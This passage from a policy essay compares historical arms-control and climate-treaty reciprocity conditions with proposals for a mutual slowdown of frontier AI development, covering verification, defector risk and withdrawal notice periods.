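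The Soviets refused, and by March 1983 Reagan had shelved the zero option and offered equal deployments instead. In February 1987 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev dropped his demand that a deal on these missiles also settle a dispute over American missile defenses. By then the United States could hardly back out. Secretary of State George Shultz thought a reversal would be "political dynamite." Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, later admitted she had supported the zero option in the hope that the Soviets would never accept it. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty in December 1987.

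Officials who had never wanted an agreement therefore ended up with one. It helped that "zero" was precise, so everyone could see that the Soviets had accepted it. Clinton could much more easily have denied that his demand for "meaningful participation" had been met. Public pressure mattered too, and Wittner gives most of the credit to the antinuclear movement. China could try the same approach by offering a specific, verifiable pause. But Bessent has never promised to match one, so he could refuse it with less political damage.

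Someone can also make an offer expecting a refusal and still be willing to go through with it, so the expectation alone doesn't show that the offer is insincere. According to the National Security Archive, the Soviet officials who drafted the January 1986 plan to abolish nuclear weapons thought the Americans were almost certain to refuse, and hoped to score propaganda points. But one of them, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, reasoned that if the Americans did accept, the Soviet Union would benefit from its advantage in conventional weapons.

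### Hidden motives, mixed coalitions and few cases

The documents that would show why someone set a condition may stay secret for decades. By May 1955 the United States and the Soviet Union were close to agreeing on the main terms of a disarmament treaty, but the talks failed. Nogee, writing five years later, emphasized the Soviet demand about foreign bases. Evangelista (1990), in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, used declassified documents to argue that the United States had not wanted an agreement. He calls this Deadlock, a game in which a party prefers no deal even to one that both sides would keep, like the country in the earlier example whose restraint cost 7. The American government released one of his documents, a June 1955 memorandum from the defense secretary, in full only in 1989.

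The intentions of closed governments are even harder to judge. A Cold War paper available from the Nautilus Institute (2012) notes that nobody in the West had access to the Soviet leaders' deliberations, so nobody knew for certain whether they would accommodate Western concerns. Outsiders know little more about what Xi would accept on AI.

Many conditions also come from groups whose members have different motives. Meta's chief scientist signed the employees' letter on the same day that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attacked rival developers for talking of "doom." The Next Web also quotes Zuckerberg as saying that tightly controlling AI would be "abandoning our values." A company's statement can hide such disagreements, as a unanimous Senate vote can.

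The seven cases are a small and uneven sample. Five concern the American government or American companies, and the two AI cases are unfinished. All seven attracted attention because somebody objected to what others were or weren't doing. When other parties meet a condition quickly, it usually becomes an ordinary treaty term and few people write about it. The table therefore probably makes reciprocity conditions look more obstructive than they usually are.

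### How far climate resembles AI

Writers on AI agreements often look to environmental treaties. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* discusses Kyoto and Paris. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) draws on the Montreal Protocol, whose success it credits to scientific agreement, available substitutes and help for developing countries. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the AI debate with the Byrd–Hagel Resolution. The comparison made here needs some care because AI and climate change differ in at least five ways.

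The most obvious difference is the number of parties. The Senate's demand covered 129 countries, whereas a handful of companies, nearly all in two countries, build the most capable AI. If each party has a 90 percent chance of accepting a limit, independently of the others, the chance that all of them accept is 73 percent for three parties and about 1 in 38,000 for 100. It is therefore much more reasonable to make a limit on AI depend on every leading developer than it was to make a climate treaty depend on every country.

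*The AI Risk Spectrum* describes the actors in AI as more diverse than those in climate policy. That is true if the actors include everyone who builds or uses AI, but only a few companies can train a frontier model. Their number could grow as the technology gets cheaper. A company that didn't want to slow down could exploit this by adding ever smaller developers to the list of those that must slow down first.

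One defector can also do more harm with AI than with climate. If one country keeps burning coal, cuts elsewhere still help, unless industry moves to that country. With AI, a single reckless company might cause a catastrophe even if all the others stopped. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two careful companies each have a 2 percent chance of causing one and a careless company has a 20 percent chance. The combined risk is about 23 percent. If the two careful companies stop, it falls only to 20 percent, so they have good reason to want the third to stop too.

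That conclusion depends on most of the danger coming from the careless company. If each of the three companies had a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined risk would be about 14 percent, and two of them could reduce it to 5 percent by stopping. Any company can justify continuing by assuming that its rivals are the reckless ones, so someone outside the companies needs to judge how careful each one is.

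Governments have a better reason to demand reciprocity on AI than they did on climate, because AI affects military power. Byrd feared that factories would move abroad. That would have hurt particular towns and industries, but it would not have left the country defenseless. A government that falls behind in AI might become vulnerable to cyberattacks or new weapons. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, supports keeping the option to slow down, but one of his main worries is that efforts at restraint could unwisely cede ground to authoritarian governments.

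The military argument is also easier to abuse, because officials can keep the evidence for a threat secret. The AI Now Institute describes how industry and national security groups use the race with China to resist regulation of American technology companies, including antitrust and privacy rules. Such rules need not slow frontier research, so whether they are justified depends little on Chinese restraint.

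The strictest form of the security argument leaves China no way to satisfy it. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China wants arms control on AI because it intends to cheat while the United States obeys. On this view, a Chinese refusal would be taken as proof of racing and an offer as a trap. The worry about cheating is legitimate, but someone making a conditional offer would say what inspections would be enough.

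American restraint might even slow China, the opposite of what Byrd feared for industry. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on if American companies slowed down. *America First*, a blog post by mtslive, argues that coordination with China is necessary only if China might otherwise overtake the United States. If Chinese developers depend heavily on American progress, the United States has less need to wait for China before slowing down. But that dependence could shrink during a long pause, so the argument is stronger for a slowdown of a few months than for one of several years.

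Verification is harder for AI in one respect. Governments can estimate carbon dioxide emissions fairly well from the coal, oil and gas a country burns, but research on algorithms is hard to monitor, as Carlsmith points out. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic and proposes that inspectors work inside companies and data centers, where they could question employees and examine hardware. This would make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run, though not necessarily a new algorithm.

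A demand for inspections is therefore reasonable. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), the Biological Weapons Convention's lack of a formal verification system permitted violations. But no inspection is perfect, so an opponent can always ask for more. A good test is whether the party demanding inspections would accept them at home. Evangelista notes that the US Navy resisted intrusive checks that would distinguish nuclear from conventional cruise missiles. Anthropic does better on this test because it let in outside evaluators before its rivals agreed to do the same.

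The last difference is speed. The treaty that countries began negotiating in Berlin in 1995 did not take effect until 2005. Finke assumes that American models are around seven months ahead of Chinese ones. He recommends letting a country leave an AI agreement with four months' notice, because a company has built a frontier data center in about that time. Roughly three-quarters of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had longer notice periods.

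A party with a seven-month lead has more reason to ask for reciprocity than one that can wait for years, because it could fall behind before it learns whether others will follow. Fast development also helps a party that wants no limit, because it could build its next models without one during a year of talks about definitions, and wouldn't have to refuse anything. A government or company that wants others to accept its offer should therefore set a deadline for their answer and say what it will do if they miss it.
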